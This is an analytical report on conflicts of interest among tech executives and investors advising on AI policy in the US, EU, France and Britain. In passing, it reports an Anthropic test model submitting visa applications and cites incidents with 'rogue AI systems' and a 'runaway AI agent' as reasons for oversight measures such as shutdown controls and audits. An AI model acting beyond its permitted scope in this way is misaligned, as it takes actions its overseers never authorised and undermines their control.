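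| Model control and accountability | Tracking or shut-off controls in AI chips | Huang, Su |

Some members or their companies have already taken positions on these issues. Zuckerberg argued for releasing models openly in a 2024 essay, though in 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which ones it released. In a 2023 manifesto, Andreessen claimed that slowing AI down would lead to deaths. In 2025, Nvidia publicly opposed building remote shut-off controls into chips, arguing that hackers could exploit them. Nvidia's objection may be sound, but abandoning the idea would also spare the company the cost and the risk of losing foreign customers.

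The members also have different interests. A requirement to test the most capable models could cost Meta and Alphabet money but barely affect Dell's server business. Strict security rules for data centres could even help Oracle if it already met them and smaller cloud companies did not. The members are more likely to unite against anything that reduces demand for computing, because nearly all of their AI businesses depend on that demand.

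An executive's company post can also change faster than their council seat. Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 and returned later that month, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang still set to testify before Congress next week* (2026). For those weeks he was a former executive, but any Nvidia shares he kept would still have given him a financial stake in the company.

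The co-chairs may matter more than any one member, because they can request information from agencies and help decide what the council works on. In September, a month before the assignment, Sacks, a co-chair, dismissed fears that AI could harm people. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). A report that played down the risks would therefore match his view. If the council instead recommended strict outside testing, that would be more surprising and would count against the idea that its members simply protect their companies.

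In November, the White House still described the report as forthcoming. According to Gold, the task force has 120 days for its own work, which would end about 12 February 2027 if the period began when it adopted its charter on 15 October. The task force plans to speak to developers of the most advanced models, so OpenAI and Anthropic may be able to influence the result without a seat on PCAST.

When the report appears, an investigator will have to separate its effects from plans the government already has. A recommendation from PCAST that companies have a system for reporting breaches and jailbreaks would match existing policy, because Emil Michael is already building one. But if PCAST recommends a narrower definition of a reportable incident and Michael then adopts it, the advice will have changed a safety provision. The investigator would then need to find out which member proposed the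 definition, whether that member's company had incidents it would no longer need to report, and whether the government's own testers had asked for the same change.

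## Investors and former executives as White House and Pentagon officials

Executives and investors who take posts in the White House or the Pentagon have more direct power over AI rules than members of an advisory council, because officials there draft orders, direct staff and make decisions. PCAST, for example, can recommend a narrower definition of an AI incident, but only an official such as Emil Michael can put it into effect.

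An adviser who drafts an executive order can shape policy almost as much as the President who signs it. In an order against strict state AI laws, for example, the drafter must choose which laws count as strict, which department acts against them and how soon. The President may rewrite the draft or change one line, and outsiders usually can't tell which. White House drafts are presidential records, so nobody can request them under the Freedom of Information Act until at least five years after the administration ends. Until then, evidence of an adviser's influence comes mostly from signatures, the wording of orders, officials' remarks and leaks.

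### David Sacks's part-time post

David Sacks was chief operating officer of PayPal in its early days and later co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures. Trump appointed him special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency in December 2024. He served as a special government employee, which let him remain a partner at Craft.

Sacks seems to have chosen the part-time arrangement. In a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren cited reports that the role had shrunk because Sacks did not want to give up his Craft investments or go through Senate confirmation for a full-time job. Sacks wrote on X that he would spend half his time on policy in Washington and half in Silicon Valley, "staying on the cutting edge".

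Sacks planned to work half of each five-day week, which comes to 130 days a year. That is exactly the limit for a special government employee, so he had no room for extra days. Senator Elizabeth Warren and her colleagues questioned his days of service on 17 September 2025, the administration's 166th business day, according to her office. Their letter (Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, 2025) cites a report that a White House colleague said Sacks had "no intention of leaving". Only a log of his days could show how many he actually worked. The number matters because Craft could keep paying him only while he kept his temporary status.

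### The two waivers

Sacks had large investments in both industries he advised on. Fortune (2025) reported that he had owned Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies, as well as shares in the exchange Coinbase and the brokerage Robinhood. He and Craft sold more than $200 million of crypto holdings, at least $85 million of which belonged to him personally.

He kept some hard-to-sell stakes in private crypto companies. On 5 March 2025 the White House waived any conflict of interest over "particular matters of general applicability" in the digital asset industry, according to The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*. That wording covers industry-wide rules but not decisions about a single company.

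The White House used the general test for waivers, which depends on the size of the interest. It reasoned that the remaining private stakes made up less than 3.8% of Sacks's investment assets and were therefore "not so substantial". The FDA has used similar reasoning for an adviser with a modest shareholding, but a small percentage of a rich investor's assets can still be a large sum. *Can there be competency without conflict in Washington?* (Shontell, 2025) put Sacks's net worth at an estimated $2 billion. If his investment assets were worth that much, 3.8% would be $76 million.

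The second waiver concerned AI. Axios (2025) reported that, according to a White House memo posted on 13 June 2025, Sacks was apparently selling his stakes in developers of AI models and in the largest computing companies, including xAI and Meta. Those sales dealt with the most obvious conflicts, because these companies have the most to lose from rules on powerful models. He and Craft kept their stakes in hundreds of smaller companies.

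Sacks said that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). In a passage of the crypto waiver quoted in Warren's letter, the White House described a smaller role for the office. It said it had consulted the office, but that the decision was "within the sound discretion of the agency", meaning the White House itself. The office may still have agreed. Warren asked whether it had, and whether the White House had consulted it before or after Trump fired the office's director.

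Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a presidential pardon in advance. In her view, they lacked an objective analysis of whether Sacks could make policy for the public's benefit.

### The count of AI holdings

In late 2025 The New York Times counted 708 technology investments that Sacks and Craft still held, including 449 in companies with ties to AI, according to Gizmodo. Gizmodo also mentions 438 "software or hardware" companies that promote AI. Some of these must be among the 449, since the two figures add up to more than 708. The overlap may help explain why the two sides saw his portfolio so differently, because a company officially categorized as software may present itself as an AI business on its website.

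The number of holdings does not show how much Sacks could gain from a particular rule. An investor in a company that uses AI to schedule dental appointments has little reason to oppose outside audits of the largest models, but might gain from blocking a state law on automated decisions if the law covered the scheduling tool.

Sacks denied that he was profiting from the job. On *All-In*, the podcast he co-hosts, he said he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of investments "at a substantial cost to my net worth". A spokesperson also denied to The New York Times that Sacks had conflicts of interest. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Marc Benioff of Salesforce defended him on X. The consumer group Public Citizen called for him to resign in a statement on Common Dreams.

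Shontell, Fortune's editor-in-chief, defended Sacks for his expertise. She asked whether readers would rather have AI policy handled by an experienced technology investor or by someone like Senator Orrin Hatch, who in 2018 asked Mark Zuckerberg how Facebook made money. She accepted that Sacks and his friends would benefit from good policy, but thought this was probably a minor drawback. Governments have other choices, though, as Britain showed by hiring AI researchers who gave up their company pay.

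Sacks said that think-tank experts in Washington "don't have a feel for how the technology industry really works" or for how damaging their ideas might be. An investor may well know what a rule would cost a start-up without knowing whether a safety test would catch a dangerous model.

Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, told NPR that he was more troubled by Sacks's judgement than by his conflicts of interest. He thought Sacks cared only about the industry's dominance and ignored public safety. If Bannon is right, Sacks would have given the same advice even after selling all his shares.

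### The Action Plan, chip exports and state laws

Sacks signed the AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025. Trump issued it under Executive Order 14179, signed in his first week back in office, which named Sacks's post among those responsible for preparing a plan. Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) describes the plan's main tools as deregulation, faster permits, government purchasing and export policy. But the plan also called for federal testing of the most advanced models for national security risks.

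Sacks's podcast helped present the plan to the public. Fortune (2025) reported that the podcast's hosts interviewed Vice President JD Vance, the White House science director Michael Kratsios and Nvidia's Jensen Huang at the launch. Huang's appearance shows how close Nvidia was to the White House, but it does not show that the company wrote any of the plan.

Sacks also worked on chip exports. Limits on selling AI chips abroad mainly protect national security, so they are not safety provisions in the strict sense, but his part in them shows how much an adviser can do. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile by a group critical of Sacks, credits him with negotiating a May 2025 deal that let the United Arab Emirates buy 500,000 American AI chips. It also calls him instrumental in allowing Nvidia and AMD to sell chips to China. Mintz's *White House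 Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions* (2025) places him among the officials resisting Congress's efforts to tighten the limits.

The Revolving Door Project says that Sacks had invested in the company that builds Nvidia's chips. The investment would have given him a reason to favour exports, but the project does not say how large the stake was or whether he still held it when he negotiated.

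The third subject, preemption, affects safety provisions most directly. By late 2025 states had passed more than 100 AI laws, most of them on deepfakes or on disclosing how models work. Sacks wanted one national framework instead, but in July the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considered "onerous". An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the department would have to win in court. Trump also directed Sacks and the science director to prepare a proposal for Congress, but the order imposed no new testing or reporting duties on developers in the meantime. If the department had won its cases quickly, the state rules would have disappeared before anything replaced them.

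The Revolving Door Project calls Sacks the order's author. NPR reported that he "helped shape" it and had advocated the idea several times before Trump accepted it. OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had also lobbied for the measure for months.

| Policy | Well documented | Less certain | Who else wanted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan | Sacks signed it, and Trump had given his post a part in preparing it | Which passages he wrote | Trump, who ordered the plan |
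| Chip exports | Sacks opposed tighter limits | How far he decided the deals with the Emirates and China | Nvidia and AMD, which sell the chips |
| Order against state AI laws | Sacks argued for it and helped shape it | Whether he was its main author | OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz |

### Whether Trump would have done the same without him

Trump wanted light regulation before Sacks had done much work. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's order on AI, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Vance, a former venture capitalist, and Kratsios supported the same approach. If Sacks had turned down the job, Trump could easily have found another investor who agreed with him.

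That explanation works best for the Action Plan. It is weaker for chip sales to China, because Trump's first administration had restricted them. BusinessWorld's *Big Tech always gets its way with this White House* (2025), an opinion column, contrasts Sacks's argument that state laws would let China "race ahead" with the administration's willingness to let China buy American chips. The column concludes that the policy served Silicon Valley. A defender could reply that the administration wanted chip exports to make other countries depend on American technology.

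The explanation is also incomplete for the order preempting state laws. Trump shelved the idea several times, which he would not have done if he had been determined to act. As an adviser inside the White House, Sacks could raise it again after each refusal, so he probably affected when the order appeared and perhaps whether it appeared at all. OpenAI and Google could also keep lobbying, but they could not draft the order.

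None of this shows that he acted to benefit Craft. The best evidence would be a provision that helped one of the firm's companies and made little sense otherwise, and none of the three policies contains an obvious example. The order against state laws could have helped hundreds of Craft's companies, along with thousands of others.

### Sacks after March 2026

Sacks gave up his post as AI and crypto adviser in March 2026 and stayed on as co-chair of PCAST. The Revolving Door Project treats the co-chair role as a new appointment, but an AFP profile on SpaceDaily had already described him as the council's chair in December 2025. Formally, he could no longer draft orders, only make recommendations.

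Sacks still spoke publicly about the President's policy. In June 2026 Trump signed an order telling the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies to work with AI companies on the security of important new models. Some people feared it could lead to an "FDA for AI", a regulator that approves models before release. According to *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), an article on the conservative site NewsBusters, Sacks replied that the order expressly ruled out a new licensing scheme. The order therefore increased the government's involvement but spared companies a licensing requirement, probably the duty they feared most. Sacks welcomed that limit, but his post on X does not show whether he had asked for it.

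### Michael and Kupor on the Super Intelligence Force

In October 2026 Trump gave the Super Intelligence Force the lead on AI. *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) uses "AI czar", the informal title Sacks had held, for Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026). It has no budget of its own.

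Clayton and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, are lawyers. The other two leaders came from technology companies:

- **Emil Michael** was Uber's chief business officer until 2017. He later ran an investment company that merged with the quantum computing firm D-Wave. He is now the Pentagon's chief technology officer.
- **Scott Kupor** joined Andreessen Horowitz when it opened in 2009 and became its managing partner. He now directs the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring.

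Michael and Kupor hold full-time posts that require Senate confirmation, so they had to file public financial disclosures, unlike Sacks. Their careers alone do not show whether they have a conflict of interest today. Uber does not build leading AI models, so Michael's old job matters less than any investments he has made since. Kupor's former venture capital firm invests heavily in AI. Partners who leave such a firm can keep a right to some of the profits from its older funds for years, so an investigator would need to check whether Kupor kept or sold any such right.

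Kupor's main job lets him help build the government's expertise. In December 2025 his agency launched the US Tech Force, a programme to recruit about 1,000 technologists for federal agencies. If some of them could test AI models, the government would depend less on what companies told it. But Kupor also helps to lead a body whose decisions could affect his old firm's investments, which could give him a conflict of interest.

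### Breach reporting and the dispute with Anthropic

The force assigned Michael to set up incident reporting. Its leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". Stan reported that the first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael went further in an interview with The Information, vowing to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that did not cooperate (*Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*). The threat was credible because the Commerce Department had already used export controls to block two Anthropic models.

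Michael was already in conflict with Anthropic, having led the Pentagon's negotiations with the company in early 2026. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused, and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld that designation 2–1 on 25 September, and Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that a California court had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

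Michael's fight with Anthropic, one of the largest AI companies, shows that former executives don't always protect the industry. But it doesn't show that he was strict about safety, since Anthropic's conditions were meant to prevent harmful uses of AI and the Pentagon punished the company for insisting on them. The dispute also gave Anthropic's competitors an opportunity to win military work. Anyone who suspected Michael of helping a competitor would need evidence that he had a stake in it or had acted at its request.

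The dispute could also weaken the reporting system. If Anthropic reported a breach to Michael, it would be giving damaging information to an official of the department it is fighting in court. It might report only what it had to, and other companies might learn to do the same. American aviation partly solves this problem by letting pilots report near misses to NASA, which does not regulate them, instead of to the agency that can take away their licences. AI companies could similarly report to a body with no power to punish them.

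### The Accord and its auditors

Before the task force existed, Trump asked the companies to regulate themselves. On 29 September 2026 Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term the administration now uses for AI. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but declined to sign, according to Stan. The one-page document, which Trump called "morally binding", had no penalties or timeline.

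On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before they know the minimum standards. This need not cause trouble, because an auditor who starts in December could spend the first weeks learning how a company works. It would cause trouble if companies chose auditors with the wrong skills or signed contracts that denied them evidence the standards later required. For example, if a standard required a company to show that it can shut down a runaway AI agent, an auditor with access to the company's policies but not its system logs could confirm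 that a shutdown plan exists, but not that it works.

Outside audit is still one of the stronger kinds of safety provision, even when it is voluntary. In September, Sacks told CBS News that it was up to developers to make their technology safe. Three months later, the White House expected them to let outsiders check whether it was.

### The federal testing centre

Government testers at the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence could check the auditors' work. In November 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported that officials had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. The story relied on two anonymous former government officials.

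On 12 October The Information reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or play down test results to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the President could bring the centre more attention and money. The White House could give the centre a larger budget to test models and still decide which results the public sees.

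Kratsios is another former AI executive. Before returning to government, he was a managing director at Scale AI, which supplies training data for AI models. The arrangement gives him some control over testers whose results could embarrass companies he has worked with, though nothing in either report suggests that he changed a finding or ordered the centre to stop publishing. The centre had also lost two directors within a few months, so its staff had no permanent leader of their own to resist pressure.

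Not all AI companies want a weak centre. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A respected government test could help a company persuade customers that its models are safe, especially if its competitors did worse on it.

### Whether the turn to audits counts against capture

The federal government went from fighting state AI laws in December 2025 to arranging outside audits a year later, even though two of the force's four leaders came from technology companies. This counts against a simple version of the capture argument, in which a government that fills its posts with technology investors will keep safety rules weak. The four questions for judging an office holder's influence help to show how strongly it counts.

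Michael can design the reporting system, and all four leaders can pressure companies, but they cannot create binding duties on their own because the task force has no legal authority. By then, Sacks could only make recommendations.

Former technology executives and investors in the same administration asked for different things. Michael asked for cooperation and threatened to use export controls, while Sacks wanted to leave safety to developers. Kupor joined the leaders' warning about late notification, but no published account describes what he wanted from the Accord.

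Six companies promised outside audits and internal safety teams, commitments they did not previously have to the federal government. The promises move towards stricter oversight and fit the government's stated aim of better self-policing, but the companies can back out without a penalty. The White House has not said who will see the auditors' findings.

Other pressures could also explain the change. Hashim and Irwin (2026) argue in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that a series of incidents with rogue AI systems, and voters who overwhelmingly want regulation, made it untenable to override state laws without an equivalent national standard. Part of their evidence is that Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes AI regulation, reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, after starting with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz and other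 donors. With midterm elections due in November, Trump had a strong reason to act whatever his officials thought.

If public pressure caused the change, executives and investors in office could not keep safety measures off the agenda, but they may still have influenced the form those measures took. A company may accept a voluntary audit to avoid a legal duty with fines, which would cost it more. Showing that Michael or Kupor steered the White House towards voluntary audits would require evidence that one of them opposed an earlier proposal for binding ones. Trump's own dislike of regulation is at least as good an explanation.

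Federal policy became somewhat stricter after Sacks left his White House post in March, first with the June order and then with the Accord. This could mean that he had been holding back stricter policy, but the incidents and the elections came in the same months and could have produced the same change if he had stayed.

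## AI executives on European, British and United Nations expert bodies

European governments and the United Nations have mostly given AI executives seats on temporary expert groups, which write a report and then disband. Members can shape the first version of an idea that lawmakers later turn into a rule, but they cannot draft orders or threaten companies with export controls, as officials in Washington can.

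### The European Commission's expert group

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018. It wanted the group to produce ethics guidelines for AI first, and recommendations on policy and investment soon after. The Commission's *Call for applications for the selection of members* provided for up to 30 members, but the Commission appointed 52. Under the call, the group's work would not bind the Commission.

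Nearly half of the group's members came from business, though the exact share depends on whether trade associations are counted. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2019), himself a member, listed 23 from companies, 19 from universities and 10 from civil society in *AI at the service of society*. Klöver and Fanta point out in *No red lines* that adding trade associations brings the business total to 26. SAP, the German software company, had three links to the group: an employee, a trade association it belonged to, and the group's chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on its supervisory board.

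Commissioner Thierry Breton defended the group's mix of members in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission* (2022), writing that its work went well beyond ethics and so needed companies of different sizes from different sectors. But internal documents show that the Commission had originally planned for more civil society members and fewer from companies, according to EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022).

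### How the red lines left the guidelines

The group asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to propose "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should rule out. After several workshops, their list included autonomous weapons, scoring citizens on their behaviour, identifying people automatically by their faces, and AI systems that conceal that they are AI.

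Metzinger told EUobserver that Ala-Pietilä, a former Nokia executive, then instructed him to remove any reference to "non-negotiable" uses. He said industry members told the group, "this word will not be in the document, or we are leaving." In the draft it published in December 2018, the group called the uses "critical concerns".

Ursula Pachl, who represented European consumer organisations, gave a similar account. She told Klöver and Fanta that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the trade association DigitalEurope, had made sure the term "red lines" was removed. The Dukakis Institute's *Tech companies shaping the rules governing AI* reports that Bonefeld-Dahl did not comment to Klöver and Fanta, but said elsewhere that the group's work was balanced and did not tilt towards industry. It also quotes a public comment in which Microsoft, a DigitalEurope member, praised the group for choosing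 "concerns" over "red lines". The comment shows what Microsoft wanted, but the company sent it after the wording had changed.

Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group for the Commission, gives a different account in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The group adopted the guidelines by consensus, so in her view no set of members could impose its opinions on the rest. Any member, including Metzinger, could have written a dissenting opinion, but none did. She writes that the most disputed points often did not divide members between industry, academia and civil society.

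The dispute over long-term risks supports her last point. Metzinger and others had written a section on the danger of very intelligent systems becoming independent of people. The academics Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi threatened to leave if it stayed, according to Klöver and Fanta, and the group reduced it to a footnote. Floridi's laboratory at Oxford took money from Google and Microsoft, but he told EUobserver that funders had no influence on his work. Many researchers without such funding also thought these risks far-fetched in 2019.

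Smuha's argument about consensus is weaker. A consensus rule stops companies from forcing words into a text but helps them keep words out, because there is no consensus if 23 members walk away. Google's representative had much less success when he proposed copying part of his company's ethics principles into the guidelines. "We said, 'sorry – but no'," the trade unionist Thiébault Weber told EUobserver.

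Metzinger also overstated the loss when he told Klöver and Fanta that no non-negotiable principles remained. The final guidelines describe certain fundamental rights as absolute and say that a system should not go ahead in a given form if no trade-off is ethically acceptable. This is a real limit, but a company would have to apply it to itself. Without a list of banned uses, a firm selling facial recognition could conclude that its own trade-offs were acceptable.

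Metzinger still thought the guidelines were better than anything in China or the United States. In extracts from an article carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called them a compromise and said he was "not proud" of them. His larger complaint was about "ethics washing", or encouraging ethical debate in order to delay or replace regulation. The group did delay its own discussion of laws, which it stopped in November 2018 to finish the guidelines on time.

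### What became of the banned uses

After a short delay, the same group, with much the same share of industry members, published its policy recommendations in June 2019. They included a ban on mass scoring of individuals and a call to define red lines with stakeholders, according to ALLAI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*. Smuha notes that the group also asked the Commission to consider mandatory audits and oversight before use for systems that could significantly affect people's lives.

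Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl had shared the drafting of these recommendations, so industry had as good a chance to block them as it had with the guidelines. Some members still found them weak. Fanny Hidvégi of the digital rights group Access Now said the recommendations lacked "clarity on safeguards, red lines, and enforcement mechanisms", as reported in the group's *EU should ban AI-powered citizen scoring and mass surveillance, say experts*. Access Now also objected, in *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions*, that the overriding aim was to get AI into use as quickly as possible.

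The AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021, turned two of the four items on Metzinger's list into bans. The bans have applied since February 2025.

| Proposed red line | Treatment in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Scoring citizens | Banned, for companies as well as public authorities |
| Identifying people automatically by their faces | Live use by police in public places banned, with exceptions such as searching for a missing person |
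| AI that hides what it is | Allowed, but people must generally be told that they are dealing with AI |
| Autonomous weapons | Outside the law, which does not cover military uses |

The Commission's first version of the scoring ban covered only public authorities. Legal scholars criticised the proposed list of bans as incomplete, and *How the EU can achieve legally trustworthy AI* (Smuha et al., 2021) asked for stronger protection against scoring, manipulation and biometric identification. Lawmakers later widened the scoring ban and added others, including one on most systems that read emotions at work or in schools.

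Company members probably got the red lines removed from the guidelines. Two members with different backgrounds say so, and the result matched what DigitalEurope's members wanted. But the guidelines were voluntary, and removing the red lines did not keep the ban on scoring out of the law. Companies could have lost more from a ban on facial recognition. The exceptions to that ban are wide, but they are for the police, and national governments had pressed for them.

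Members of the group disagreed about its legacy. When the group's mandate ended in July 2020, DIGITALEUROPE (2020) presented the group's last report as finding that Europeans were well protected and that a lack of skills and data was holding AI back. A few months earlier, Metzinger and the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts.

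### France's committee on generative AI

France's prime minister, Élisabeth Borne, set up a committee on generative AI on 19 September 2023 and gave it six months to propose changes to the national AI strategy. Hôtel de Matignon's *La Première ministre, Élisabeth Borne, a installé le premier comité* (2023) lists its 15 members, who included Arthur Mensch, co-founder of the AI developer Mistral; Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist; and Joëlle Barral, a scientific director at Google. The others included an economist, computer scientists, a law professor and a trade union official.

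Mistral was less than five months old. Another member, Cédric O, was France's minister for digital affairs until May 2022 and then became a Mistral adviser and shareholder. According to French press reports, he paid less than €200 for shares that were worth about €23 million on paper by the end of 2023. The announcement of the committee described him only as a consultant and former minister.

During the committee's six months, the EU was deciding what the AI Act would require of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Mistral, Meta and Google build such models.

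| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | The European Parliament votes for duties on all developers of foundation models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. More than 150 executives sign an open letter against its text, which Cédric O helps to organise |
| 19 September 2023 | Borne sets up the committee |
| October 2023 | Negotiators move towards stricter duties for the most powerful models only |
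| November 2023 | France, Germany and Italy oppose binding duties and propose codes of conduct, with no penalties at first |
| 8 December 2023 | Negotiators agree on a law with binding duties |
| 13 March 2024 | The committee gives its report to President Macron, and the European Parliament passes the AI Act |
| August 2025 | The duties for general-purpose models begin to apply |
| August 2026 | The Commission gains the power to enforce them |

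Mensch publicly argued that the law should regulate products and uses, not the underlying models. LeCun similarly argued that it should not regulate research and development. The French government's position in November was close to theirs. Under this approach, if a hospital used a model to sort patients, the hospital's system would have to meet the law's requirements, while the company that trained the model would follow a code it had helped to write.

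That arrangement has a serious weakness, because a hospital cannot inspect how a developer trained a model, and thousands of products may share the same fault. Mensch's best counterargument was that a model's danger depends on its use, so rules for every model would burden small developers whose products harmed nobody.

### Whether the French seats mattered

The committee's task was the national strategy, and it did not produce France's position on the law. Its report, which came three months after negotiators had settled the law, mostly recommended public investment of about €5 billion a year for five years, along with more computing power and easier access to data.

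Mensch and Cédric O could probably have made the same case to the same officials if Borne had left them off the committee. A seat gave them regular contact with officials and showed that the government trusted them on AI, which could also have helped them. But both had that standing before September 2023, Cédric O as a recent minister and Mensch as the founder of the company France hoped would compete with OpenAI.

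Germany and Italy took the same position as France without having anyone on a French committee. Germany had its own developer, Aleph Alpha, and all three governments worried about falling behind the United States. American companies were also lobbying. In 2023, 86% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI were with industry, according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023), an article by campaigners against corporate lobbying. The heads of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft travelled to Europe to meet leaders, which did not require a seat on an expert body.

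France lost on its main demand. Under the final law, every developer of a general-purpose model must have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training data. Most must also document how the model works. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must test them, reduce the dangers they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

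The final law gave the companies some relief. Parliament's version would have required all developers of foundation models to look for and reduce foreseeable risks, while the final law limits this duty to the most powerful models. Mistral's models at the time were probably below the threshold. Developers who release their models openly, as Mistral and Meta often did, are exempt from some of the paperwork unless a model poses a systemic risk. But negotiators had started to favour a two-level system in October, before France and its partners objected, so the idea did not come from those objections, though they may have affected the details.

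The law also kept a form of the codes that France preferred. *Regulating AI Agents* explains that developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply, but the legal duties apply whether or not they sign. Campaigners say that companies secured a code that is weaker than it should be. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* attributes this to structural advantages that large companies had from early in the drafting. Mistral signed the code in 2025 and Meta refused.

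In late 2026 the duties on general-purpose models remain in force, but the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses, such as AI in education or the courts, to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Mensch's 2023 proposal relied on regulating how people use AI, and many of the EU's rules on use do not yet apply.

Mensch was still criticising European regulation in May 2026, when he told a parliamentary inquiry under oath that it was heavier than elsewhere, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026). But he devoted far more of his opening statement to public purchasing, electricity and faster permits. Mistral was then worth €12 billion and expected to reach €1 billion in revenue by the end of the year. Its growth makes the fear that binding duties would put European developers out of business look exaggerated, though one company's case cannot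 show that the law is harmless. Mistral's customers include the French state's digital directorate and its employment agency, so more public purchasing could be worth more to the company than an exemption from the AI Act.

### Matt Clifford and Britain's AI institute

Critics of executives in office have a harder case to make against Matt Clifford, because he helped build a body that tests companies' models for danger. He co-founded Entrepreneur First, an investment firm that backs people before they start a company, and later advised the British prime ministers Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, and Keir Starmer, of Labour.

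In 2023 he helped Sunak's government set up a taskforce on advanced AI models and became vice-chair of its advisory board. He was also one of the prime minister's two representatives for the AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. That June he had warned in a television interview that within two years AI could help people make weapons capable of killing many humans. He later said the headlines had not reflected his full view.

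At Bletchley, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Sunak announced that the taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Leading companies agreed to let governments test their models, though the agreement was voluntary.

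Some researchers saw the summit as a success for the companies. Gina Neff, who directed a technology research centre at Cambridge, said they had "very skillfully" set the terms of the debate, according to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *AI* (2023). A focus on catastrophic risks can draw attention away from nearer problems such as biased hiring tools and make the companies' products look more powerful. That focus also led to an institute that finds flaws in those products, which would be an odd thing for the companies to want if they were steering the agenda purely for their own benefit.

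Clifford, like the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, had experience of building organisations, which the institute needed at the start. This may be the best example in Europe of someone from business bringing expertise into government. Clifford does not deserve all the credit, since Hogarth led the taskforce, Sunak gave it money and political support, and the heads of three AI companies had already alarmed Sunak.

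Clifford also had little to lose from the tests, because Entrepreneur First invests in young companies, few of which train models large enough to interest the institute. He may have supported the tests sincerely and still found them easier to support because they mostly affected other companies.

### The action plan and the missing bill

Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. That month the new government asked Clifford for a plan to use AI for economic growth. His AI Opportunities Action Plan was published on 13 January 2025, and the government accepted nearly all of its 50 recommendations in full.

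Most of Clifford's recommendations were about growth. He wanted the government to increase its AI computing capacity twentyfold by 2030, create zones where companies could build data centres more easily, and make it easier to train models on copyrighted work. He also recommended continuing to support and expand the safety institute and spending more on regulators' AI skills. Under another proposal, every regulator would publish a yearly report on how it had helped AI innovation. This would give regulators a reason to be lenient, because they would not have to publish a matching report on the harms they had prevented.

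Clifford remained chair of Entrepreneur First, which had backed hundreds of start-ups, many working on AI. British codes let him keep those interests if he declared them. A national plan to spend more on AI helps nearly all of these start-ups at once, so stepping aside from individual decisions, such as a contract for one start-up, would not have removed the conflict. Starmer then made Clifford his adviser on AI opportunities, a post Clifford left in mid-2025 for family reasons.

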